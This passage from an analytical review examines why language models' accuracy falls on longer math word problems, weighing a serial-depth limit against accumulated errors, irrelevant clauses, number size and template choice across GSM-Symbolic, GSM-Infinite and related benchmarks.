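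GSM-Infinite is a limited test of depth because its program sets the operation count but not the serial depth. The published curves therefore do not show whether long chains are harder than wide graphs of the same size.

### Problems longer than the training examples

A decline can also begin where the training examples end. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on iGSM, an artificial set of grade-school problems. The models had 124 million parameters and a design like that of GPT-2. In training they saw only problems with up to 15 operations, each with a solution that worked out one quantity per sentence. Their accuracy on longer problems then fell quickly:

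| Operations | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 58.0% |

The same small network solved almost all problems with 15 operations, but its accuracy was 41 points lower on problems with 23. Its depth had not changed, and the calculation in each sentence was no harder. The most likely explanation is that the model had not learned to organise solutions of this length.

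Something similar may have happened in GSM-Symbolic. If most GSM8K problems take three or four operations, a P2 problem that takes eight or ten is longer than nearly all of them, including the examples in the prompt. The comparison is loose because the models surely saw other mathematics in training, but it fits the pattern-matching hypothesis better than it fits a limit on layers.

Another experiment by Puduppully and colleagues makes it harder to dismiss depth completely. They trained models on solutions from unrelated problems, so that the steps these models learned to write had nothing to do with the question. The models still solved nearly all problems with up to four operations and 82% to 96% of those with five to seven. At 15 operations they scored only 20%, not far above the 15% or so that a model could get by always answering zero. (In iGSM, reading a number from the text counts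 as an operation, so four operations involve less arithmetic than they would in the phone problem.)

These models must have computed their answers internally, since the text they wrote was useless. If ordinary models also do part of the computation internally on short problems, GSM-Symbolic results may partly reflect limited depth after all, because the internal part would fail first as the problems grew. But the experiment forced the models to work without useful steps, and a model trained on valid steps would probably rely on them.

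The accuracy of reasoning models can also fall steeply over just a few steps. *Ceiling of a Task* describes a test in which Qwen3 models had to track an object through a series of rotations. For each rotation, the prompt listed the result from all 60 possible orientations, so each step required only a lookup. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. Without a chain of thought, it never got more than 3%, so writing out the steps made up for much of what a single pass could not do. Chains shorter than 512 tokens did not help. With eight rotations, the model has to find the right entries among 480, so its errors may well come from losing its place among them.

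### Scores of newer models

Most of the models in these tests are at least two years old. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a re-run mainly about irrelevant clauses, tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,000 questions from the base set. It describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart.

Faulty questions cause some of the remaining errors. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, translated the templates into 14 other languages and checked for faults in every template on which Claude Opus 4.8 made a mistake. One question asked how much more likely one dice result was than another but didn't specify whether the answer should be a ratio or a difference in percentage points. About 95% may therefore be close to the highest score a model can fairly reach on the original questions.

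These re-runs use only the base set, and Długosz and colleagues also left out P1 and P2. The best evidence on the harder versions is still o1-preview's 94.0% on P2 in 2024. Current models are much stronger than o1-preview, so they very probably solve nearly all the P2 problems that have a clear answer.

Long generated problems have remained difficult for longer. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) lists GSM-Infinite scores of 87.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 47.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9.0% for QwenLong-L1. These scores come from tests on long inputs, where GSM-Infinite pads its problems with irrelevant statements, so they are not comparable with the thresholds from 2025. In the original tests, padding the inputs to 32,000 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall score from 2,187 to 564.

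*R-Horizon* (2025) uses artificial tasks made up of several problems that depend on one another. The tasks are meant to expose failures that get worse as reasoning gets longer. The paper also cites earlier findings that accuracy declines once a chain of thought exceeds some optimal length.

### Flat scores and the depth hypothesis

The scores of o1-preview are nearly flat, as the depth hypothesis predicts for a model that writes out its steps. But they would also be flat if a single pass could handle all ten operations, so they do not show whether the limit exists or where it lies.

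Gemma2-9b-it and Llama3-8b-instruct also wrote out their steps, so the limit on computation within one forward pass doesn't explain their declines in accuracy as clauses were added, unless their written steps left too much computation between one token and the next.

This weaker form of the depth hypothesis fits the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 fairly well. A reasoning model typically restates quantities, breaks calculations into small pieces and returns to earlier lines, which reduces the work in each pass. But returning to earlier lines can improve accuracy by correcting misread sentences and arithmetic slips, and reinforcement learning may also have improved R1's choice of operations. The gap shows that V3 had enough layers to solve the problems with suitable written steps, but it is unclear how much of R1's advantage came from smaller steps.

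The four versions of GSM-Symbolic on which accuracy stays flat also cover only a short range of problem lengths. Ten operations is few for a model like R1, whose accuracy stayed above 50% up to about 100 operations. R1's eventual decline is no better evidence for a depth limit than the earlier declines of weaker models, because the individual operations do not get deeper as the problem gets longer.

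Planning is the part of the task that could require more sequential computation as problems grow. iGSM problems include quantities that the answer does not depend on, and the solutions in the training data leave them out. To write such a solution, a model may have to trace the dependencies from the question back to the given numbers before it writes its first line, and this chain grows with the problem. A reasoning model can avoid this by writing out a plan or by calculating quantities it may not need.

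It is unclear how much of this planning happens in one pass. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions with unnecessary steps, the models also wrote unnecessary steps. When the researchers changed only the quantity a problem asked for, the solutions included calculations that belonged to the original question. A solution without unnecessary steps may therefore reflect patterns in the training data more than a plan the model worked out in advance.

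## Other causes of the decline: accumulated errors, distraction and template choice

A model that writes out its steps can lose accuracy on longer problems just because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened at the other steps, and one mistake is enough to spoil the answer. It then solves a problem of n steps with this probability:

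accuracy = pⁿ

If a model gets each step right with independent probability p, adding k steps multiplies its accuracy by pᵏ, regardless of the problem's original length. With p at 95%, the model solves 81% of four-step problems, 66% of eight-step problems and 54% of twelve-step problems. Accuracy falls in this calculation even though every step is equally hard, and the result doesn't depend on the number of layers.

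### Errors that accumulate

If every added clause brought the same number of steps, a model would keep the same share of its correct answers from the base set to P1 as from P1 to P2. The scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues published give these shares:

| Model | Share kept, base set to P1 | Share kept, P1 to P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 0.86 | 0.61 |
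| Gemma2-27b-it | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Only GPT-4o-mini fits the formula. The other five models lose a larger share with the second clause.

Unequal clauses weaken this test, because the second clause may add more steps than the first. To account for Gemma2-9b-it's result, it would have to add about 3.3 times as many (the ratio of the logarithms of the two shares). In the phone problem, the first clause instead requires three operations and the second requires one, but other templates may differ.

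However, all the models answered the same kinds of problem, so the ratio should be about the same for each. It is 3.3 for Gemma2-9b-it, 1.6 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini. Averaging over templates of different lengths makes the comparison slightly less precise, but probably not enough for one set of step counts to fit all three models.

GSM-Infinite allows a cleaner test because its program counts the operations. Under the formula, a model whose accuracy falls to 50% at some number of operations should fall to 10% at about 3.3 times that number. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, every model with measured values for both thresholds fell to 10% sooner than that. The ratio was 2.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.7 for GPT-4o and 1.6 for o3-mini. The formula also predicts that accuracy drops most over the first few steps, but the measured curves begin nearly flat.

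The accuracy of the small network that Puduppully and colleagues trained on problems of up to 15 operations departs even further from the formula. The network scored 98.8% at 15 operations, which implies 99.92% accuracy on each operation. At that rate it would score 98% at 23 operations, but it scored 58%.

Mistakes accumulate, but each step also seems to become less reliable as problems get longer. One reason may be that longer solutions are less likely to have appeared in training. According to a summary by Mirzadeh and colleagues, *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues, found that the full calculation behind an answer had appeared in the model's training data much more often when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. Xiao and Liu, in conference slides on why models struggle with longer problems, cite the same paper as finding that even training on detailed written steps does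 not overcome this.

The formula also assumes that no model ever repairs a mistake, as reasoning models can when they return to earlier lines.

### Slips in arithmetic

The simplest mistakes to count are wrong calculations, which affected 1.7% of Gemma2-9b-it's written equations on the base set and 2.9% on P2. If a base problem takes four equations and a P2 problem eight, as in the phone problem, slips alone would leave these accuracies:

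- base set: 0.983⁴ ≈ 93%, compared with an actual score of 79.1%
- P2: 0.971⁸ ≈ 79%, compared with an actual score of 41.8%

Slips would therefore make the model lose about 15% of its correct answers between the two sets, but it actually lost 47%. Slips alone would bring accuracy down to 41.8% only if a P2 solution had about 30 equations. Even the 15% may be too high, because slips that cluster in a few solutions spoil fewer answers than slips spread evenly.

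The formula would explain all the failures only if the error rate per step were about 6% on the base set and 10% on P2, more than three times the measured slip rates.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov put more weight on arithmetic errors in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024). They gave two models thousands of plain additions and fitted a curve for how accuracy falls with the number of digits and carries. The curve predicts that Llama3-8b-instruct gets all three operations in one GSM-Symbolic template right 98.2% of the time, and Phi-3.5-mini 82.1%. They argue that extra clauses must therefore lower accuracy exponentially, even if a model translates the problem into operations perfectly.

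That is true, but the size of the effect varies widely between models. At the same rate per operation, Llama3-8b-instruct would still get eight operations right 95% of the time, yet it scored 28.3% on P2. Phi-3.5-mini would get them right 59% of the time, not far above its P2 score of 44.8%. But the same rate would give Phi-3.5-mini only 77% on four operations, which is less than it scored on the base set, so it probably makes fewer slips in written solutions than its addition test results suggest. The numbers in that template also run into the hundreds, which makes the sums harder than in many other problems.

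Calculation slips do seem to be the main difficulty for one weak model, Phi-2. Długosz and colleagues found that it did significantly worse on the base set than on the 100 original questions, but that the difference disappeared when it wrote its solutions as Python code and the computer did the calculation.

In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Qiu, Yao and colleagues (2024) similarly divide the work of solving GSM8K problems into "arranging" (deciding what to calculate next) and "executing" (doing the calculation). They measured the fraction p of single calculations that each model got right, then averaged pⁿ over the problems' lengths n to find the highest score the model could reach given its calculation errors. Finally, they gave the weaker models a plan written by GPT-4 that contained no calculations.

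| Model | Single calculations right | Highest score that slips allow | Actual score | Score with GPT-4's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8b | 86.1% | 59.5% | 36.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama2-7b | 85.5% | 58.3% | 26.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama2-13b | 89.9% | 67.8% | 38.8% | 64.0% |

For the two Llama models, the plan closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the actual score and the limit set by calculation slips. It helped the smallest Qwen model much less, perhaps because that model was worse at following the plan. (Some of the limits published for stronger models look wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo got 99.9% of single calculations right, which allows 99.6% over four steps, not the 94.4% listed.) The test used ordinary GSM8K problems, so it doesn't show what happens as clauses are added. But it does show that weak models can lose more answers by choosing the wrong calculation than by miscalculating.

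### Clauses that add no operation

A clause can lower accuracy without adding steps to the solution. In GSM-NoOp, another version of their benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues added statements that look relevant but do not affect the answer. The models again wrote out their steps.

| Model | Accuracy on NoOp | Points lost, base set to NoOp | Points lost, base set to P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 18.0% | 63 | 43 |
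| Llama3-8b-instruct | 18.6% | 56 | 46 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 22.3% | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 30.0% | 58 | 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.1% | 38 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 32 | 7 |
| o1-mini | 66.0% | 29 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 77.4% | 15 | none |

Every model in the table lost more accuracy from added irrelevant statements than from two added clauses that were necessary to solve the problem. Irrelevant statements do not change the operation count or serial depth of the correct solution, so added depth cannot explain this loss.

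In the printed kiwi problem, the correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. In another, a shopper buys school supplies at stated prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The current prices total $291, but o1-preview reduced each by 10% and answered $261.90. The models had enough layers to do these extra calculations, and did them correctly.

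Mirzadeh and colleagues observe that models tend to turn statements into operations regardless of what the statements mean, for example by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication. Doing this in the P2 phone problem would give the right answer, because the discount does apply.

Worked examples did little to stop models from using the irrelevant statement. Eight solved versions of the same question without that statement left accuracy about the same for the stronger models in the comparison, although some weaker ones improved a lot. Eight other NoOp questions, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant statement, made no difference to Llama3-8b's score and slightly lowered that of a Phi-3 model.

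Faulty questions may explain some of the loss. Apple did not release its NoOp data, so the re-run described in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used 945 new questions, with irrelevant statements written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the statements and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On those 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

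One of the rejected statements reported that officials had reclassified three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers. This could easily change the player's total, so it is reasonable for a model to use it. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so for that model at least, the loss was large in one study and almost zero in the other because the questions differed, not because of progress since 2024.

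The filter may have made the test too easy, though, by keeping only statements that a language model can easily recognize as irrelevant. The selection also depends heavily on the checker, since a second one kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%. Ambiguity doesn't excuse the mistakes in the printed examples, because a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi and the shopper asks what to pay now.

NoOp is only indirect evidence about P1 and P2, where the added clauses affect the answer. It shows that models can misread a clause badly enough to lose many points even when the clause adds no depth. They could misread a relevant clause in the same way, for example by applying the $0.3 price to the whole call instead of the last 35 minutes.

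### Longer text, deeper problems and wider problems

Added clauses also make the text longer. To test the effect of length separately, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *CAN LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?*, created E-GSM by having GPT-4-turbo pad the GSM8K test questions with extra narrative over four rounds. They told the model to leave the conditions, their order and the answer unchanged. The average question grew from 77 tokens to 386.

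Between the original questions and the fourth round, accuracy fell by an average of 15 points for four commercial models and by 17 points for open models trained on ordinary solutions. Even Claude 3 Opus, the best of the commercial models, lost more than 10 points. Human checkers judged 94.5% of a sample of the padded questions acceptable, so faulty questions could explain a few of the lost points but not most of them.

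One example shows how padding can lead to an error. Each ice cube cools a coffee by 13 degrees and weakens it by 12 millilitres, and someone wants to cool it by 65 degrees and add 15 millilitres of cream. Five cubes weaken it by 60 millilitres, and the cream brings the total to 75. Given the padded question and an ordinary prompt to think step by step, the model made no arithmetic mistakes but left out the cream. It got the right answer when prompted to list the known conditions and the goal before solving.

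Długosz and colleagues found a similar result with the small model gemma-2b. Its drop in accuracy between the original questions and the base set was no longer significant when the worked examples began by listing the given quantities and the goal. This is weak evidence, because gemma-2b solved only about a tenth of the questions in either set in the original study.

Text length alone probably explains little of the decline in GSM-Symbolic. The phone problem grows from 35 words in the base version to 67 in P2, while E-GSM added about 300 tokens and lowered the models' accuracy by less than half as much as Gemma2-9b-it's fell on P2. Both benchmarks may give a model more statements to keep track of, and the ones in P2 are harder to ignore than background detail.

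*MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) separates depth from width by generating word problems from trees in which each statement follows from the ones below it. The problems can vary in depth (the length of the chains of dependent steps), width (the number of facts to combine), tree shape and sentence order. Models did worse as the trees grew deeper or wider, and accuracy fell more with width than with depth. On the hardest set, o1 solved only 5% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 11%.

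If serial depth were the main obstacle, adding depth should have hurt accuracy more than adding width, but it did not. This result is not decisive, because a model may answer a wide problem by writing a single long sum, such as 5 + 8 + 3 + 9 + 4, and giving the total at once. That requires several additions in one forward pass, while a deep problem prompts the model to write one step at a time. A wide problem also has more quantities for the model to lose or mix up, which is closer to what happened with the cream. Sentence order also affected accuracy, although reordering sentences changes neither the depth nor the number of operations.

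### Chance and the choice of templates

Statisticians have disputed how much of the GSM-Symbolic decline is real, mostly for the easier versions. Ivanova and colleagues, in ICLR Blogposts, compared each model's score on the 100 original questions with its score on the base set. The difference was not statistically significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse and one, Llama3-8b, did better. Two of these four, Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b, are among the models whose published results look wrong.

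They then tested two groups of seven largely unrelated models and found weak evidence of an overall decline (one-sided p-values of 0.02 and 0.04). They suspect that larger numbers caused some of the decline. For example, a child has 62 toys in one original question, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it cannot reproduce the original question and always produces harder sums.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers in the base set tend to be larger than in the originals. They re-ran 20 of the models with a method that treats the 50 versions of each question as related, and found a significant change for only eight. For four of those eight, the change was no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers.

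In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumption that a model has a fixed probability of answering each question correctly. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, and someone who does not should fail every time. For some questions, Gemma2-9b solved the original but not all the versions with new names.

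Changing a name adds no arithmetic, so it is reasonable to find the variation interesting. But the variation does not show that models do worse on the base set than on the original questions, which was the disputed claim.

The critics also offered a simple explanation, without any appeal to pattern matching, for why scores vary more on P2. If a set has N questions and a model's average accuracy is a, the standard deviation of its score across sets should be at most

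100 × √(a(1 − a)/N)

percentage points, provided that its successes on different questions are independent. This limit is highest when accuracy is 50%, so the spread should widen as scores fall towards it.

The formula explains only part of the increase. With 100 questions per set, the formula's limit on the spread for Phi-3.5-mini rises from 3.8 points on the base set to 5.0 on P2, while the reported spread rises from 3.4 to 6.3. Gemma2-9b-it's spread on P2 is also above its limit, at 6.0 points compared with 4.9. The paper reports 100 templates for each version of the benchmark, but these spreads would be easier to explain if the P2 sets were smaller. With 50 questions per set, the limit for both models would be about 7 points.

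If P2 uses fewer templates, part of the change from P1 to P2 could come from which problems remain, and the shares kept in the accumulated-error test would be less reliable. Making 50 versions of each template does not remove this uncertainty, because the versions share the same structure. With 50 templates, the choice of problems alone could give the P2 average a standard error of up to 7 points for Gemma2-9b-it and up to 5 for GPT-4o. Gemma2-9b-it's 26-point fall from P1 to P2 is too large for this to explain, but GPT-4o's 6-point fall could be mostly due to chance.

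## The same word problems answered with and without written steps

The depth hypothesis makes its clearest prediction when a model answers the same problems twice, once with written steps and once without. Any confusing wording or irrelevant detail is present both times, so if accuracy falls much faster as problems get longer when the model must answer immediately, the extra fall is related to the missing steps.

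*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, reports an early comparison of this kind. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on worked solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. But the worked solutions also taught the model to call a calculator, which replaced its own results with correct ones. The model trained to give only the final answer had neither written steps nor a calculator. Kurtulush cites the result as confirmation of a limit on single forward passes and attributes that explanation to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, but they gave no explanation and said only that it was important to let the model write the full solution first.

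### Three models, two conditions

Kurtulush tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B, which have 28, 32 and 64 layers. The models answered 800 questions from each of GSM8K, MATH and two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, plus all 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. Without chain of thought (CoT), Kurtulush prompted the models to answer directly and limited their output to 32 tokens on GSM8K and the multiple-choice questions, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. With CoT, the limit was 2,048 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on the two mathematics benchmarks.

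| Model | GSM8K, no CoT | GSM8K, CoT | MATH, no CoT | MATH, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1 | 91.1 | 16.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 | 73.6 | 4.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9 | 93.8 | 31.9 | 87.3 |

Written steps raised accuracy by at most 4.6 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks. On HumanEval, they raised scores by 23 points for Qwen-32B and 9 for Llama-8B but lowered Qwen-7B's score by 29. HumanEval is a poor test of depth because a model that writes a program directly still writes up to 256 tokens.

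Kurtulush registered the hypotheses publicly on 9 May 2026, having already seen Qwen-7B's overall scores on GSM8K and MMLU but no breakdown by problem length. The prediction that steps would help greatly with mathematics held for all three models. A second prediction, that they would do harm on multiple-choice questions, failed. (An early draft did report such harm, but its scoring script had taken the first standalone capital letter in each output as the answer.)

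Models with more layers did not always score higher. Llama-8B has four more layers than Qwen-7B but scored nine points lower on GSM8K without CoT. It also scored 17 points lower with CoT, so it was probably just worse at mathematics.

### Where accuracy falls

The breakdown by number of steps, given here for Qwen-32B and again in percent, is more informative. For GSM8K, Kurtulush counted the calculator calls in the reference solution. For MATH, the measure is rougher and based on the number of equations.

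| | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, number of problems | 48 | 444 | 294 | 14 |
| GSM8K, no CoT | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, CoT | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, number of problems | 231 | 336 | 175 | 52 |
| MATH, no CoT | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, CoT | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

With chain of thought, the GSM8K scores are about what a constant error rate of 2% per step would produce: 98% after one step, 95% after two or three, and 90% after five.

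No constant success rate per step fits the scores without CoT. To get 54% of the problems with two or three steps right, the model would have to succeed at each step about 78% of the time. At that rate, it would solve 78% of the one-step problems and between 22% and 37% of the problems with four to six steps, but it solved 54% and 18%. Accuracy stays flat up to three steps and then drops sharply, which is roughly what the depth hypothesis predicts.

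The drop from 53.8% to 18.0% is based on hundreds of problems and is much too large to be chance. Accuracy on the shortest and longest problems is far less certain. Qwen-32B got 26 of the 48 one-step problems right, which is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 67%, and one of the 14 longest, which is compatible with 1% to 32%.

The flat start may also be an artefact of the counting. According to Cobbe and colleagues, every GSM8K problem takes between two and eight steps, so there should be no one-step problems. They added the calculator calls to the solutions automatically, and their software often skipped lines that could have had one, so many of the 48 "one-step" problems are probably longer problems with missing calls.

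The 32-token cap on output could exaggerate the drop that follows. It leaves enough room to write "50 × 0.5 = 25, 25 + 6 = 31", and Kurtulush accepts that it doesn't enforce a single forward pass. If Qwen-32B sometimes wrote a line of working despite the prompt, this would have helped most on problems with two or three steps, since the working for longer ones would not have fit.

A larger study, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), compared direct answers with CoT for 14 models on 20 datasets and recorded where in the output each answer began. On GSM8K, direct answers began after 22 to 37 characters on average, which leaves room for little more than a phrase like "The final answer is". Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.5% under those conditions, somewhat more than the 13.8% that Kurtulush measured. Hidden working therefore probably didn't inflate Kurtulush's overall scores by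 much, though nobody has made the same check for the scores by number of steps.

MATH shows no sharp drop. Qwen-32B's no-CoT accuracy in each column is about 70% of its accuracy in the column before. This may be because equations are a poor measure of steps, or because MATH problems differ in many other ways, but only one benchmark shows the predicted shape. Kurtulush's third breakdown, for HumanEval, looks unusable because its no-CoT scores average 16%, which matches a figure from a draft in which correct programs were wrongly marked as failures. The corrected overall score is 62.2%.

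### Steps are not the same as depth

Kurtulush calls the number of steps "serial depth", but the two can differ even in short problems. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The solution multiplies 4 by 2, multiplies the result by 12 and divides by 16, so it has three steps and a depth of three. Another problem asks how much food a kennel's dogs eat in a week if three German shepherds eat 5 kilograms each per day and two bulldogs eat 3 kilograms each. The solution multiplies 3 by 5 and 2 by 3, adds the results and multiplies the sum by 7. It has four steps but a depth of three, because the first two multiplications don't depend on each other.

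Beth's problem belongs in the 2–3 column and the kennel problem in the 4–6 column. The drop between the columns could therefore come from more operations, greater depth, or both. Kurtulush released the data, so anyone could label the 800 problems by depth and see whether depth or the number of operations better predicts the no-CoT scores. Without that analysis, the experiment supports a limit on how much calculation a model can do before answering, but is only weak evidence that depth sets the limit.

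Problems with more steps also tend to have more text and more quantities to track. Reading difficulties alone can't explain the drop, because the same model lost only three points between the same two columns with CoT. Reading difficulties could still matter more when the model can't restate what it has read.

### Knowing the steps but not being able to do them

A model that answers a word problem at once has to both work out which operations the problem needs and carry them out. Sprague and colleagues separated these two tasks. They had models write a plan for each GSM8K problem as a Python program, which names every operation but contains none of the results. The model then either answered immediately or worked through the plan in writing. In a third variant, a computer ran a program that the model had written. Accuracy is in percent.

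| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1 | 39.1 | 32.8 |
| Written plan, then direct answer | 19.6 | 42.2 | 39.3 |
| Written plan, then written steps | 78.7 | 94.7 | 92.0 |
| Program run by a computer | 80.3 | 94.4 | 90.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B could write a correct program for about four in five problems, but giving it a plan did not improve its direct answers. The two stronger models gained a few points. This suggests that without written results, the main obstacle was doing the calculations. With written steps, by contrast, Gemma2-9b-it failed on P2 mostly because it chose the wrong calculations.

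Kurtulush concedes that CoT might help simply by providing more computation, since a model that writes hundreds of tokens does far more, both in total and in sequence, than one that writes a few. Sprague and colleagues raise the same objection and note that a fair comparison would give both conditions equal computation. The written plan also helps address this objection, because it gives the model many extra forward passes, and these barely helped when the text contained no intermediate results.

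*Ceiling of a Task* provides similar evidence from reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Erasing each model's chain of thought and then making it answer lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of harder mathematics problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but scrambling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. The models therefore need the chain's readable content. That content often includes the answer itself, so erasing the chain removes more than the intermediate steps.

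Across other kinds of task, written steps help mainly when the task involves calculation. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found average gains of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. In their own tests, as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

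This fits the depth hypothesis only loosely, because tasks without arithmetic can also involve chains of dependent steps. MuSiQue questions, for example, require several facts in sequence, but CoT brought no overall improvement on them. A dependent chain is therefore not always enough to make written steps useful. The chains in MuSiQue may be short enough for one pass, or the models may have guessed the answers from partial clues.

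### Larger numbers

Sprague and colleagues also used GSM8K-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones. Larger numbers can make a problem much harder without changing its operation count or serial depth. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K-Hard, direct | GSM8K, CoT | GSM8K-Hard, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.5 | 6.0 | 85.4 | 34.4 |
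| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.4 | 26.2 | 92.7 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 26.0 | 95.8 | 60.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2 | 32.3 | 96.1 | 50.8 |

GPT-4o lost more than half of its correct direct answers and more than a third of its correct answers with CoT. If longer GSM8K problems tend to involve larger numbers, part of the drop that Kurtulush measured could come from the arithmetic within each step rather than the length of the chain. The high scores with CoT limit how much this can explain but do not rule it out, since a model may compute a product like 24 × 35 correctly when that is its only task but fail when it must also use the result in the same pass.

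Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, varied the two factors separately. Their benchmark, GSM-AB, has 100 word problems for each combination of two to six operations and numbers of three to six digits. They keep the structure of a calculation fixed while changing the length of its numbers. These are the scores, in percent, of Qwen3.5-27B when it wrote its steps in ordinary language:

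| | 2 operations | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers | 99 | 97 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| Six-digit numbers | 73 | 58 | 51 | 27 | 21 |

On problems with six operations, using six-digit numbers instead of three-digit ones lowered accuracy by 66 points. The model understood the problems but could not do the arithmetic, since it still scored 92% on the hardest combination when it wrote each solution in the programming language Lean and a computer did the calculations.

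A sum with six-digit numbers itself takes many steps to calculate. A model that writes only the result has to do most of that work in the passes that produce the digits, so these failures may well fit the weaker depth hypothesis, in which a single written line requires too much computation. Most numbers in GSM-Symbolic are much smaller, so the effect should be much smaller there too.

### GSM-Symbolic without written steps

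Kurtulush also ran the three models on 800 questions from the GSM-Symbolic base set in both conditions. The change from the GSM8K score, in percentage points, is in brackets.

| Model | No CoT | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% (−3.9) | 84.6% (−6.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1% (+0.4) | 79.5% (+5.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 30.4% (−9.5) | 90.1% (−3.6) |

The test was meant to show whether the models had memorised GSM8K. Kurtulush argues that memorisation would shrink the gap between the two conditions once the names and numbers changed, but the gap stayed at 60 to 65 points. The high scores with CoT do make it unlikely that the models were reciting memorised solutions. If they had memorised final answers, however, changing the numbers would widen the gap, because those answers would no longer help a model that answers without written steps. The gap did grow by six points for Qwen-32B, because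 its no-CoT score fell by almost a quarter. The larger numbers in the base set could also explain that fall.

Changes of a few points mean little here because the 800 questions come from at most 100 templates and scores on this benchmark vary between laboratories. When Długosz and colleagues re-ran the original study, Mistral-7B scored 33.0% on the base set instead of 41.1%, and Phi-3-medium scored 88.2% instead of 82.5%.

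### The missing test on P1 and P2

The base set has no added clauses, so these results don't show how added clauses affect a model that must answer immediately. No published study appears to have tested P1 or P2 without written steps. Cost is very unlikely to be the reason, since Kurtulush's entire study used less than $5 of computing.

Such an experiment would give the same models all four versions that Mirzadeh and colleagues created (M1, the base set, P1 and P2), both with and without written steps. To prevent written steps in the second condition, the software could supply the opening of the answer and accept only a number from the model. Using only problems whose answers fit in one token would ensure that this condition tests a single forward pass. All four versions would have to use the same number ranges.

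The test needs models that start well above GPT-4o's 58.8% on GSM8K. Qwen-32B solved only 30% of the base questions without CoT, so it might get almost nothing right on P2, and with scores that close to zero, we couldn't see the shape of the decline.

Someone would also have to work out each template's operation count and serial depth, because they lead to different predictions. In the phone problem, with the discount taken as given, the first added clause adds three operations and the second adds one, but each increases the depth by one. If accuracy depends on the number of operations, most of the loss should come with the first clause, whereas if it depends on depth, the second clause should reduce accuracy about as much as the first. One template isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but 100 templates with 50 sets of numbers each could be.

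GSM-AB would be a good basis for a cleaner test. Liu and Ran arrange the operations in balanced trees, so six operations have a depth of only three. Comparing these problems with matching ones that chain six operations one after another, using numbers of the same size, would show how much accuracy a model loses to depth alone.

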